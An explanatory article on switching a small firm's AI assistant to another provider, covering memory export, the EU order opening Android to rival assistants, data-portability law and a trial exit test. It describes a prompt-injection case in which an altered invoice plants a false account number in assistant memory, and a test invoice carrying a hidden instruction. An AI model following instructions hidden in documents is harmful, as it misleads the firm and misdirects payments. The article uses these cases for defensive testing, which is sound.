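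Exported memory needs the most care. A file that describes an employee's contacts, habits, current projects and health appointments would be valuable to a thief, and it would probably sit in a downloads folder. It could also carry an attack. If an altered invoice had caused the old assistant to store a false account number for a hotel, the new assistant would import that number as fact, with no sign that it came from a stranger's PDF. A small firm would be safer leaving the memory behind and having each employee write half a page of preferences for the new assistant. They would lose some detail but know what was in the file.

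### What the law requires

European law has done more to open up phones than to open up AI app stores. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The order covers 11 Android features (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*). Users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it perform actions in other apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has until July 2027 to make these changes, which must give rivals the same access as its own Gemini (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*). It must also share anonymised search data with competitors by January 2027.

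Google objects that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety protections built into the hardware and invite serious security failures. The danger is real, because an assistant that can operate every app on a phone is a powerful confused deputy, which attackers can trick into misusing its access. OpenClaw's users learned what can happen when a badly secured assistant has access to all their accounts. But prompt injection can mislead Gemini too, so this is partly an argument against giving any assistant that much access. Google's stronger argument is that it can test and update Gemini itself but would have to rely on other companies to secure their assistants. Google also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. Much will depend on whether it is allowed to require rivals to meet the same security standards as Gemini, and whether it applies those standards fairly.

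The order lets a user choose a different assistant, but it doesn't require the old one to hand over skills, settings or memories. Two other EU laws come closer to requiring this. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have given a company and pass it to another. The right belongs to individuals, so an employee could use it to obtain their own conversations, but the firm couldn't use it to obtain its expense rules. European regulators also interpret the right as excluding what a company infers about someone, which may rule out much of an assistant's memory.

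The Data Act is more useful to a firm. Its rules on switching between cloud services, which have applied since September 2025, entitle business customers to change providers and take their data. The required notice can be no longer than two months, and the transition should normally take no more than 30 days. A subscription to an AI assistant probably counts as a cloud service under this law, but it is less clear how much of an add-on's configuration the provider must hand over. Neither law can ensure that a skill will work under a different model.

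### An exit test for the firm

The manager can learn most of what matters by moving two add-ons to a second assistant for a trial. The invoice skill and the expenses server are a good pair because the skill is a folder the firm holds, while the server is a service that needs a login. The trial should use made-up invoices and a test account at the vendor, so the company behind the second assistant receives no real data.

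1. Write ten tasks with known answers, such as "enter this 184-euro hotel bill". Include an invoice with a hidden instruction and a request to approve a payment, which the assistant's login should not allow.
2. Run each task three times on the current assistant, because a model can answer the same request differently.
3. Copy the invoice skill from the folder of approved skills, check its hash, and install it in the second assistant. Note whether it can run there without network access and with only one folder open to it.
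4. Connect the expenses server, and write down every permission that the new assistant asks for.
5. Run the ten tasks three times again, and record each failure, its cause and who fixed it.
6. Cancel the second assistant's access at the vendor, and delete the skill and the test files.

The manager should record hours of work and days of waiting separately. The results might look like this:

| | Invoice skill | Expenses server |
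|---|---|---|
| What broke | The new assistant had no local virtual machine | The vendor had not approved the new assistant |
| What fixed it | Running the script in the platform's container | A request to the vendor |
| Work | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Waiting | None | 6 days |
| Limits lost | The platform now receives whole invoices | None, because the login still allows only drafts |

The firm has two skills and six connections to outside services. At three hours per skill and five per connection, moving everything would take 2 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 36 hours, or nearly a week's work for one person. The six days of waiting could overlap if the manager wrote to all the vendors at once. The estimate is rough because the new assistant may already have a mail connection, and the customer records may take far longer than the expenses.

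The manager should be similarly cautious about differences in answer quality. If the old assistant got 29 of its 30 runs right and the new one got 26, the difference could easily be chance. But following the hidden instruction even once is a security failure, and if the new assistant does so, the manager should look for another assistant, however well this one handles the bills.

It makes sense to repeat the test once a year and whenever the platform announces a retirement. Between tests, the firm should keep the originals of its instructions, reference files and permission lists in its own shared folder and treat the copies inside the assistant as disposable. Keeping a second assistant connected all year would make leaving faster still, but it would also send the firm's data to another company every day for a move that may never happen.
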